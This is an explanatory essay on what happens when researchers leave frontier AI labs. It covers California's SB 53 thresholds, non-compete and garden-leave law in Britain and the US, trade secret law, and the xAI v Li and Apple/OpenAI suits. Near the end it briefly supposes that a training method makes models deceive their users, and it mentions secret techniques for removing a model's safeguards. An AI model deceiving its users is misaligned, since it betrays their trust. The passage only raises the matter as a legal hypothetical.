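Suppose several researchers leave a large lab in early 2027 and found a company in San Francisco. They raise $2 billion from investors, none of whom controls the company, and they have no customers.

They can easily afford to cross California's computing threshold. Assume that one chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Using 10<sup>26</sup> operations then takes

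$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

which costs about $139 million, or 7% of the money raised. With 20,000 chips, it takes nearly five months.

The company starts a training run in June 2027 that it intends to take past the threshold. It releases the model in January 2028, earns $600 million by the end of that year, and offers the model in Europe as well as California. Its main duties change as follows:

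| Stage | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments, before June 2027 | None under SB 53 | None for systemic risk |
| Training run, from June 2027 | Report critical safety incidents; make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the run will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Release, January 2028 | Publish a basic report on the model, including its intended uses and any restrictions | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
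| January 2029, after a year with $600 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and comply with it; publish summaries of risk assessments | Same as before |

The company becomes a frontier developer under California law on the day it starts the training run. From then on, the law also prohibits it from stopping safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. But the company has no duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Even the duty to report incidents may not apply at first, because a model arguably becomes a frontier model only when its training has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

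Under SB 53, when a smaller frontier developer founded by departing staff releases a model, it must publish a report listing details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but not test results. If the company keeps the model for internal use, as Safe Superintelligence might, it doesn't have to publish the report. SB 53's penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so the smaller company faces no fine under that clause if it fails to publish a required report.

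The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so the company has no framework duty until January 2029. By then it has spent 19 months training and selling a frontier model. New York's rules would leave the same gap. An earlier version of those rules included a $100 million threshold for computing costs, according to Maldonado, and this company would have passed it during its first large training run.

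If a company like Google controlled the new lab, Google's revenue would count and the framework duty would apply from the start of the run. A minority investment wouldn't have this effect. The founders could also stay below the computing threshold by adapting a strong open model or distilling one (training a smaller model to imitate it). Maldonado points out that these methods reproduce much of a large model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

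California's lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they acknowledged in SB 53 that those companies' models might one day need further legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, partly so that "large frontier developer" covers "well-resourced frontier developers". A lab with $2 billion in the bank is well-resourced, so a test based on funds raised or training costs would fit that aim better than the current revenue test.

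### Do people who leave move to safer labs?

More of DeepMind's leavers went to Anthropic than to any other company, and Anthropic has a reputation as the most cautious of the large labs. If it deserves that reputation, many of these skilled people moved to stricter safety rules. The problem of staff leaving safety commitments behind would then be smaller than the number of moves suggests.

Safety may have had little to do with their choice. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash-heavy offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits join Anthropic for the money rather than the mission.

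A researcher who joins Anthropic for its shares still works under its safety policy, but may be less willing to stay through a long pause.

Researchers accept salaries about 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish their work than for similar jobs that don't, according to studies cited by Schneier on Security. If strong safety practices had a similar appeal, careful labs could pay new staff less, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

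Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause, and every strong researcher it hires helps it build more capable models sooner. The destination figures cover only people who left DeepMind and count them all equally, so a dozen leading researchers who founded a lab with $2 billion and no safety framework would hardly change the percentages. Their lab could still do more harm than hundreds of moves to Anthropic prevent.

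## Can a lab stop its staff from joining a rival, and does the delay help safety?

A lab in London can sometimes stop a departing researcher from joining a rival for six months or a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, where a contract term imposing such a wait is void. A wait lets some of what the researcher knows go out of date before a rival can use it. It might also help a lab get through a safety pause without losing staff to competitors, but once it ends, the researcher can build whatever the new employer asks for.

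### How a court tests a non-compete

English courts treat a non-compete as unenforceable unless the employer shows that it is reasonable, as the Department for Business and Trade explains in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). Most American states that allow non-competes use a similar test.

To enforce a non-compete, an employer needs a legitimate business interest to protect. Courts commonly accept confidential information and customer relationships, but not a mere wish to face less competition. In *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to keep an engineer out of the lifting-machinery trade for seven years, because an employer doesn't own the general skill a worker gains on the job. An AI researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying is probably skill of this kind, while the unpublished results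 of a training run are confidential information. The two are hard to separate in practice, and it is easier to prove that someone took a job than that they used a secret in it, which is one reason employers like non-competes.

The restriction must also go no further than it has to. Judges look at how long it lasts, what work it covers and where it applies. British employers most often choose six months, and twelve months is the next most common choice. The Department for Business and Trade expects courts to accept longer restrictions only in exceptional circumstances.

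Suppose the researcher from the invented case works in London and knows the unpublished results of the lab's latest training runs. A court has a fair chance of enforcing a clause that bars them from training large models at a direct competitor for six months, since those results would help a competitor now. A two-year ban on any work in AI would probably fail, because it would keep them out of a medical imaging company that has no use for the lab's secrets and would still apply long after most of the results were out of date.

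If a non-compete clause is slightly too broad, courts can sometimes delete the excessive part and enforce the rest. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a recruitment firm had barred a departing executive from being "interested" in a competitor for six months, which would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in one. The UK Supreme Court deleted that restriction and upheld the rest. The six months had ended nearly two years before the ruling, so an employer that wants a non-compete to work has to get a temporary court order within weeks.

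Many people comply with a ban on joining a rival without making their employer go to court. The loser of an English case generally pays the winner's legal costs, and the Department for Business and Trade worries that workers obey clauses that no judge would enforce. A rich lab can therefore use an unenforceable clause to delay a researcher's move.

### Could a lab argue that it is protecting the public?

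A lab might defend a non-compete by arguing that a careless rival would use the researcher to build something dangerous. No well-known ruling settles whether a court would treat preventing this as a legitimate interest, but older cases suggest the argument would be hard to win.

Judges consider the public interest when they decide whether to enforce a promise not to compete. Thorsten Nordenfelt, a Swedish arms maker, sold his guns and ammunition business and promised to stay out of the trade anywhere in the world for 25 years. In *Nordenfelt v Maxim Nordenfelt* (1894), the House of Lords enforced the promise. Lord Macnaghten held that a restriction must be reasonable for the public as well as for the parties, and remarked that the British public could hardly suffer if someone stopped selling weapons abroad. But the danger of the product only helped to answer the objection that the restriction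 might harm the public. The court was protecting the interest of the company that had bought the business. Courts also scrutinize restrictions on employees more strictly than restrictions on people who sell a company.

Courts can also reject a non-compete on public safety grounds. In *Valley Medical Specialists v. Farber* (1999), the Arizona Supreme Court refused to enforce one against a lung specialist, largely because patients needed to be able to choose their doctor. A researcher who wanted to leave for a more careful lab could make a similar argument.

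An ordinary non-compete is also poorly suited to protecting the public, because it blocks moves to careful rivals but allows dangerous work at companies that aren't competitors. A judge who accepted public safety as a legitimate interest could still find the clause too broad.

The lab would do better to argue that the clause protects confidential information. If the researcher knows how to get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, that knowledge is confidential as well as dangerous, so the lab can defend the clause on ordinary commercial grounds. The court would still be protecting the lab's information rather than the public, and the lab could stop enforcing the clause whenever its commercial interest changed.

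### Why labs in California can't use non-competes

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code makes a contract void to the extent that it restrains anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership.

For years some federal judges recognized another exception, for narrow restrictions that left a person plenty of other work. The California Supreme Court rejected it in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed that for 18 months after leaving he wouldn't do the same kind of work for clients he had recently served there. The court held the term void even though he could have worked for anyone else. A California lab therefore can't make such a ban enforceable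 by narrowing it. A six-month ban on joining three named rivals is as void as a ten-year ban on all AI work.

Two additions to the law took effect in January 2024. Section 16600.5 applies the rule to non-competes wherever and whenever the employee signed them, and lets the employee sue an employer that tries to enforce a void one. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful to put a void non-compete in a contract, and required employers to tell affected staff by mid-February 2024 that their existing non-competes were void.

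Courts outside California don't have to follow these additions, so a researcher who signs a non-compete elsewhere and then moves to California may still be bound by it. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, had a one-year non-compete under Massachusetts law. He left to join a California subsidiary of a rival, Fanatics, and moved to the state. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), a federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that stopped him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. An English court might issue a similar order against a London researcher who moved to California, though the old lab could have trouble enforcing it in California.

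Garden leave is also hard to use in California. Most employees there can resign without notice, and a contract that made someone stay on the payroll for a year to keep them from joining a competitor would probably be void for the same reason a non-compete is.

### The rest of the United States

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole country. Its April 2024 rule would have banned almost all new non-competes, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, holding that the commission had no power to make it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and, according to the Department for Business and Trade, opened a public inquiry into non-competes the same month. The law on non-competes still varies by state.

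Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, already bans non-competes for employees who earn less than about $123,000 a year, but few frontier researchers earn that little. In March 2026 the state extended the ban to employees at every salary. The change takes effect at the end of June 2027 and will cover contracts already signed. After that, labs will be unable to use non-competes to hold staff in Washington or California, the two West Coast states where the largest American AI developers have their headquarters.

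Florida's CHOICE Act of 2025, by contrast, lets employers use non-competes or garden leave of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. The employer must give them a week to consider the terms and tell them in writing that they may consult a lawyer. It must pay their base salary during garden leave and can't require them to work after the first 90 days. If the employer asks a court to enforce a qualifying agreement, the judge must order the employee to comply unless the employee or the new employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that an exception applies.

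No leading frontier lab has its headquarters in Florida, and a lab that moved there to use the act might struggle to recruit, because researchers who can choose between several employers are unlikely to accept a four-year restriction on joining a rival.

### Google DeepMind's non-competes

Google can't use non-competes in California, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had imposed non-competes on some of its British AI staff. Some people who worked on the Gemini models had to wait six months before joining a competitor, and some senior researchers a year. DeepMind kept paying at least some of them while they weren't working, so their non-competes worked much like garden leave.

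Former staff complained more about the wait than about money. One told Business Insider that companies don't want to hire someone who can't start for a year, which is "forever in AI". A large lab can probably hold a job open for a famous researcher, but a start-up that needs its first ten engineers this month may not be able to, so a year's wait may push people towards big companies.

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. He called such contracts an abuse of power and told people not to sign them. He had left DeepMind himself and knew the staff, but he also worked for a company that wanted to hire them.

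Google replied that its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests, because of the sensitive nature of the work. This defense closely follows the legal test and concerns Google's business interests. Google didn't claim that the restrictions kept dangerous technology away from careless companies.

That claim would have been hard to defend. According to Nolan's figures, most of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined labs with published safety policies. Not all of them had non-competes, but if those with non-competes chose similar employers, DeepMind mostly delayed moves between labs with safety policies. The non-competes also didn't stop people from leaving.

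### Britain's plans to restrict non-competes

In May 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced a three-month limit on non-competes but never acted on it. In November 2025 the Labour government published a new set of options for limiting them. The table applies these options to a hypothetical London researcher who earns £250,000 at a company with thousands of staff and has a twelve-month non-compete.

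| Option | Longest wait for this researcher |
|---|---|
| Limit every non-compete to three months | Three months |
| Limit by company size, for example three months above 250 employees and six months below | Three months |
| Ban all non-competes | None |
| Ban them below a salary threshold | Twelve months, if £250,000 is above the threshold |
| Ban them below a threshold and limit them to three months above it | Three months, if £250,000 is above the threshold |

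The Competition and Markets Authority, which polices competition in the UK, supports banning non-compete clauses below a salary threshold and limiting their length above it, according to Taylor Wessing's *Competition and Markets Authority publishes response on reform options for non-compete clauses* (2026). Under that plan, DeepMind could still delay its best-paid researchers from joining a rival, but only up to the time limit, and the delay would still have to be reasonable.

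On September 29, 2026, 22 founders and executives, including senior figures at the AI start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent Laboratories, published an open letter, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth* (Koopman, 2026) reports. Former DeepMind staff founded Inherent, according to the Ukrainian-language *Britain Plans to Scrap the Non-Compete Rules That Angered AI Start-ups* (Sizov, 2026). The signatories asked ministers to go further by banning lengthy restrictions after a job ends and curbing long notice periods and garden leave. They called the lack of progress "a classic collective action problem" because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs, which is much the same reason labs give for not pausing alone.

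When Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced legislation on non-compete clauses on October 9, he did not say how it would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). John Healey confirmed the plan in the Budget a few weeks later, and the government will publish the details early in 2027 (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Consultancies vulnerable as government plots non-compete axe*). So courts still judge DeepMind's non-competes by the old test of reasonableness. Banks and hedge funds are lobbying against the change. Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds and banks oppose UK plan to restrict non-compete clauses* reports that some leading hedge funds keep portfolio managers out of the market for 18 months to two years, longer than anything former DeepMind staff have described.

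Even a complete ban on non-competes might not free researchers much sooner. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that lawyers expect firms to respond with longer notice periods and more garden leave. *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (Lyon, 2026) reports that some finance and large technology companies already require notice periods of up to 18 months and keep staff on garden leave for part of that time. Sizov reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods too. The Department for Business and Trade also expects that some employers would take deferred pay away from people who join a competitor.

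English courts limit garden leave as well. In *William Hill v Tucker* (1998), a bookmaker wanted to keep a senior dealer at home for his six months' notice. The Court of Appeal refused, because his contract didn't give the firm that right and he needed to practice his skills to keep them. A lab can avoid this result with a garden leave clause in the contract, but a judge may still enforce only as much of it as the lab's interests require. AI researchers could argue, as the dealer did, that a long absence damages their skills.

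Safety has hardly figured in this debate. The Department for Business and Trade lists four objectives: a more mobile workforce, easier recruitment, more competition and innovation, and protection for workers. A reform that achieves all four would probably let AI researchers move to start-ups sooner, whether or not those start-ups test their models.

### How far the field moves during a year's leave

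The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If someone stays away for $L$ months, the best score rises in the meantime by about

$$14 \times \frac{L}{12} \text{ points.}$$

| Time away | Where it comes from | Rise in the best score |
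|---|---|---|
| 3 months | The limit that Britain announced in 2023 | 3.5 points |
| 6 months | DeepMind's shorter non-competes | 7 points |
| 12 months | DeepMind's longer non-competes | 14 points |
| 18 months | The longest notice periods Lyon describes | 21 points |
| 48 months | The maximum under Florida's CHOICE Act | 56 points |

The last figure assumes that a two-year trend continues for another four years, so it is only a rough guide. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, a researcher would miss as much progress in six months of leave as they now miss in twelve. Faster progress would also weaken the lab's case for a long restriction, because its secrets would lose their value sooner.

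These points are a rough measure of how stale the researcher's knowledge becomes. Someone who leaves a leading lab today knows how to build today's best models, which in a year will be about 14 points behind the new best. But some knowledge ages faster than the rest. The best settings for one training run may be useless in a few months, while the ability to tell a promising experiment from a hopeless one may last for years. The researcher may also have worked on unreleased models that were ahead of the public scores.

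How much the delay protects the old lab depends on how far behind the rival is. If the rival is $g$ months behind and both labs improve at the same speed, then after $L$ months away, the researcher's knowledge is $g - L$ months ahead of the rival's.

If the rival is three months behind and the leave lasts twelve, the researcher's knowledge is nine months out of date on arrival and includes few useful secrets. If the rival is 18 months behind, the researcher is still six months ahead of the new colleagues, or about 7 points on the index. A fixed delay therefore protects a lab better against its closest competitors than against companies far behind. Those companies may also have the weakest safety rules, since the closest competitors are mostly large labs with published safety policies.

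A twelve-month leave also slows the rival by less than 14 points, because the rival's other staff keep working. If one excellent researcher would speed up a rival's progress by 2% (an invented figure), keeping that person away for a year would slow the rival by 2% of 14 points, or 0.28 points, which is about a week of progress. The delay would matter far more if it kept a whole founding team from starting a company.

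Even a large slowdown would improve safety only if somebody used the time well. A rival with no weapons tests could spend the extra months designing some or training a larger model. Regulators might or might not finish a rule in that time. The index measures what models can do, so it would rise by the same amount whether the rival became more or less careful. Making a safety-testing specialist wait could even do harm, since that person couldn't improve the new employer's tests until the wait ended.

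### How a delay could protect a pause

The stronger safety argument for non-competes is that a lab is more likely to keep a promise to pause if its researchers can't go straight to a competitor.

In the hypothetical pause, ten researchers gave up unvested shares worth $3.2 million to accept offers worth $3.3 million over two years, and forty more people followed.

Now suppose all 100 researchers have a twelve-month non-compete, their unvested shares stop vesting when they resign, and the rival's shares vest evenly from the day they start there. This again ignores salaries. A researcher who left would work for the rival for only one of the two years and receive half of the $3.3 million, or $1.65 million. Staying is worth almost twice as much. Even a six-month wait would reduce the offer to about $2.5 million. The first ten therefore stay, the share price doesn't fall any further, and nobody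 else has a reason to go. The rival could still hire them by compensating them for the wait, but that would cost at least $1.55 million more per person.

Garden leave might not have this effect, because a person's old shares may keep vesting during the leave unless the contract prevents it. The first ten would then receive $1.6 million from the old lab during their year of leave and $1.65 million from the rival the year after. The total of $3.25 million is slightly more than they would get by staying, so they would resign and start the same chain of departures, although none of them could help a rival for a year.

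That year could be enough for a short pause. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was to last at least six weeks. If a researcher quit on the first day of such a delay and had to wait six months before joining a competitor, the delay could be over long before they started. A pause of several years, which Holden Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need, would outlast any non-compete that an English court is likely to enforce.

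This argument is weaker because the labs that have paused so far, Anthropic and OpenAI, are in California, where they can't use non-competes to stop staff from joining a rival. For the same reason, OpenAI's board couldn't have used a non-compete against the employees who threatened to join Microsoft in 2023. Where non-competes are legal, they also bind people who want to leave because their lab has broken a safety promise, which gives the lab less reason to fear losing them.

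### Who can lift the restriction

Non-competes and garden leave apply whether staff leave for a careful competitor or a careless one. A lab could try to enforce them only against people going to careless rivals and let others join careful ones at once. But a researcher it held back could then argue in court that the lab didn't need to protect its secrets, since it had let colleagues with the same secrets go to other competitors.

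An employer can also offer to waive a non-compete in exchange for something. Arthur Andersen tried this with Edwards. As the firm collapsed in 2002, it sold part of its tax practice to the bank HSBC, which offered Edwards a job. Andersen would release him from his non-compete only if he gave up most of his legal claims against the firm. He refused, and HSBC withdrew the offer.

An AI lab could bargain in the same way. In a hire-and-license deal, a start-up outside California could release its whole research team from their non-competes in return for a licensing fee, even if the buyer had weaker safety rules. An employer also saves money by ending garden leave early, which Florida's act allows with 30 days' notice. The public has no right to object to either decision.

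Unless the lab lifts the restriction early, it ends on a fixed date, whether or not the rival's safety practices have improved. A researcher who has spent twelve months at home can then join the rival and work on a model that nobody has tested.

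## What can trade secret law keep a departing researcher from doing?

A researcher who leaves a lab can't take its code or use its secret methods for a new employer, even in California, where non-competes are void. This duty has no fixed end date. But the researcher can usually start at a rival the next day, and trade secret law doesn't require either the researcher or the rival to build safely.

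AI companies increasingly rely on trade secret law. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers describe these suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former staff, because engineers are scarce and other intellectual property rights protect little of an AI system.

### How a claim works

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets the owner of a secret sue in federal court. Most states have similar laws of their own. Under the federal act, the owner has to establish three things:

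1. The information is a trade secret. It must have economic value because other people don't know it and can't easily find it out. The law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that a frontier model's weights and the private methods used to train it comfortably qualify.
2. The owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. In its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, Elon Musk's company xAI listed security training, background checks, disk encryption and a confidentiality agreement that every employee must sign.
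3. Someone misappropriated it. That means acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came by improper means such as theft or a broken promise of secrecy, or disclosing or using it without consent. Working out the same thing independently is legal, and so is taking apart a product bought on the open market.

A judge can forbid a threatened disclosure before it harms the trade secret's owner. To recover money, the owner must show what it lost or what the other side gained, or ask for a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount. Suppose a rival saves $30 million by using a stolen training method and the owner has no other losses. The court could award that $30 million plus up to $60 million more. The award wouldn't rise if the rival had used the method to build a model that could help someone make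 a biological weapon, because the calculation covers only commercial losses and gains.

Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison per count. Prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner and knew the owner would be harmed.

### Files, memories and skill

xAI wrote in its complaint that trade secrets protect nearly all of its developments, including "know-how". Courts don't go that far, because general skill is no more a trade secret than it is grounds for a non-compete.

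A researcher who leaves without any files can still violate trade secret law by using remembered information. In *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008), an employee of a firm that ran pension plans left and contacted its clients from memory. The Ohio Supreme Court held that a client list can be a trade secret whether someone copies it or memorizes it. The results of failed experiments can be trade secrets too.

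For the researcher in the invented case, the law would probably apply like this:

| What the researcher brings to the new lab | Likely position under trade secret law |
|---|---|
| A copy of the old lab's training code | Forbidden, and the copying often leaves evidence |
| The exact settings of an unreleased model, from memory | Probably forbidden, but hard to prove |
| Knowledge that an unpublished training method failed | Possibly forbidden |
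| A sense of which experiments are worth running | Allowed |
| The old lab's unpublished weapons test | Probably forbidden |
| A safety method that the old lab has published | Allowed, unless a patent covers it |

The fourth item may be the most valuable to a lab trying to catch up, and trade secret law leaves it alone.

### The inevitable disclosure doctrine

Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, some courts have stopped people from taking a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), William Redmond, a senior PepsiCo manager who knew the company's plans for its sports drinks, accepted a job at Quaker, which owned Gatorade. A federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months, although nobody had shown that he took any documents.

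If courts applied the inevitable disclosure doctrine to AI, labs would have something close to a non-compete that no employee had agreed to, because a researcher who knows one lab's plans for its next model can't forget them while planning a rival's model.

California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, as Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the state's Court of Appeal refused on that ground to keep a lock maker's former vice president of sales from working for a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar limit. A judge can't use it to stop someone from taking a job, and any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

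### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Trade secret law can still keep a researcher accused of copying files out of a job in California, as it did Xuechen Li. Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. xAI alleges that on July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares, he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. It also alleges that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on August 19.

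xAI sued Li on August 28 for trade secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and unlawful computer access. It alleges that he admitted taking the files in a handwritten document and again in meetings, with his lawyer present.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li on September 2. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that Lin would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its confidential information. It also barred him from discussing generative AI with those companies' staff. OpenAI withdrew its offer.

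While it lasted, the order restricted Li more than DeepMind's non-competes restrict its staff, because it covered conversations as well as jobs. It would have been much harder to get against someone who had left with only their experience. Ending the ban depended on the deletion of files, not on how carefully Li's next employer tested its models.

Li also faced a criminal investigation. The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers, according to his court filings. When xAI demanded details of his devices and accounts, he invoked his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Lin ruled that he had to sit for questioning but could refuse individual questions. The court scheduled a hearing on a longer-lasting injunction for December 2, 2025. In a June 2026 ruling in xAI's separate case against OpenAI, Lin noted that Li had refused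 to say whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI. She mentioned no judgment or criminal charge against him.

### What xAI had to allege about OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, which had recruited Li and seven other xAI employees. OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the suit. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a case. If they would, the suit continues to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

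Lin set out her provisional reasoning in the court's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) on January 30. xAI could make OpenAI liable by alleging facts that plausibly showed one of the following:

- OpenAI itself acquired, disclosed or used xAI's secrets.
- OpenAI encouraged xAI's employees to do so.
- The employees used the secrets in their new jobs at OpenAI, at least partly for its benefit.

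xAI's strongest allegations concerned Li and another engineer. The second engineer allegedly copied source code to his own device a day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before he started there. OpenAI replied that he had deleted the material before joining. Lin found nothing to suggest that he used the code at OpenAI. If copying alone were enough, she wrote, a company would risk a lawsuit whenever a new hire had secretly taken files from an old employer.

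The remaining allegations were weaker. A finance executive had reacted angrily when xAI asked him to sign a form as he was leaving. Two employees had shared information with an unnamed third party, one had tried and failed to open an xAI document, and xAI described no specific actions by the last two.

On February 24 Lin dismissed the suit but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports. She added that xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former employees. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI's early success against Li had made the larger case harder. Because the restraining order kept him out of OpenAI, xAI couldn't argue that he had used its secrets there.

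xAI then asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused, on the ground that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

The new version of the suit focused on Li's job interview. xAI alleged that OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, and that his slides covered xAI's training recipes and which of them worked best. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend, which leaves xAI few options except an appeal. Her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* rests on three points.

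She held that asking candidates about their work is routine in hiring and doesn't amount to asking for secrets. She also found no facts showing that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing a trade secret. The first slide was marked "confidential", but it was unclear whether Li had shown it to anyone, and the interviewers could have taken the word to refer to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. Even an interviewer who recognized a secret wouldn't have "acquired" it by listening, because courts read that word in the federal act to require active conduct.

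Lin contrasted this with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which a company allegedly received a report marked with Genentech's name and the word "confidential", along with an instruction not to show it to others. A lab that accepts such a document faces much more legal risk than one that lets a candidate talk.

Li lost his job offer and had his devices seized, while OpenAI won both rulings. So far the law has worked much better against a researcher accused of taking files than against the company that wanted to hire him. Researchers therefore have a strong reason not to take files when they leave, but rival labs can keep hiring them.

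### Proving that a rival used a secret

If xAI's suit had survived, xAI would still have had to prove that OpenAI used what the employees took. Use of a training method is harder to prove than use of a customer list. A competitor with a customer list starts calling the customers, but a better training method might show up only as a better model, and rival labs release better models all the time anyway.

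When a company develops a technology unusually fast, courts sometimes infer that it used a competitor's trade secrets. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused former executives of taking its code to a start-up, which demonstrated advanced self-driving ten weeks after one of them had left. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. The start-up had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. A judge found this evidence strong enough to justify a preliminary injunction.

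Beck Reed Riden doubts that the approach will transfer easily to frontier models, partly because even their developers don't fully understand how they work. This may overstate the problem, since an engineer can check whether training code contains a rival's settings without understanding the model's inner workings. An engineer could also use experiment logs to find out when a lab first tried a method and who suggested it. Getting those logs is harder, because a court won't order a rival to hand them over until the plaintiff has plausible evidence that the rival used its secrets.

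### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees. The suit concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but it includes the kind of allegation that xAI lacked. One of the former employees, Tang Tan, spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple alleges that he used its secret project names to question job candidates about unreleased products and told them to bring batteries, circuit boards and other parts to "show and tell" interviews (Tilo, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*).

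The other, an engineer named Chang Liu, allegedly kept an Apple laptop and used a security flaw to download dozens of confidential files while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. If Apple can prove this, it will have shown that a senior OpenAI officer sought out secrets and that an OpenAI employee took them while doing OpenAI's work. xAI's allegations mostly concerned what people had done before they joined OpenAI. OpenAI responded that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

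On November 27 OpenAI countersued Apple, alleging that an employee who worked at OpenAI for six months before Apple rehired him gave Apple confidential details of a new device and other hardware plans (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* (Hines, 2026) reports that the employee allegedly moved dozens of documents to his own devices and then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request.

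OpenAI also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts so that Apple can later accuse almost anyone who leaves of theft. According to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026), OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple uses such practices to "trap" departing workers. Apple denies the claims and says that OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. Both sides' claims were still pending at the end of November 2026.

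If OpenAI's account of the iCloud accounts is right, an employer could use trade secret law to discourage job moves that no contract could forbid. The federal act offers some protection by letting a court order a trade secret owner who sues in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI invoked this rule against xAI, but Beck Reed Riden notes that such awards are rare and that a weak case alone usually doesn't justify one.

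### Secret dangers and secret safeguards

Secrecy can help safety when the secret is dangerous, such as a way to remove a model's safeguards. Trade secret law may keep the method from a careless lab for longer than a non-compete would, because the protection lasts until the method becomes public or the other lab works it out on its own. AI research moves quickly, though, so either may not take much more than a year.

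But safety techniques can be trade secrets too. According to Beck Reed Riden, the secrets xAI accused OpenAI of taking included "proprietary safety tuning protocols". xAI said the topics in Li's slides included training for model behavior and problems found during training. If a lab discovers that a popular training method makes models deceive their users, the finding could be a trade secret, and a researcher who warned their next employer about it could be breaking the law. The researcher may disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this exception doesn't cover telling a new employer.

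The new lab can look for the same flaw itself, if it thinks to. The old lab can also publish the finding, after which anyone may use it. Publishing works well for a method that makes models more honest, but less well for a set of test questions about biological weapons, which would lose much of its value as a test and might teach someone something dangerous. Labs could share those questions privately under confidentiality agreements.

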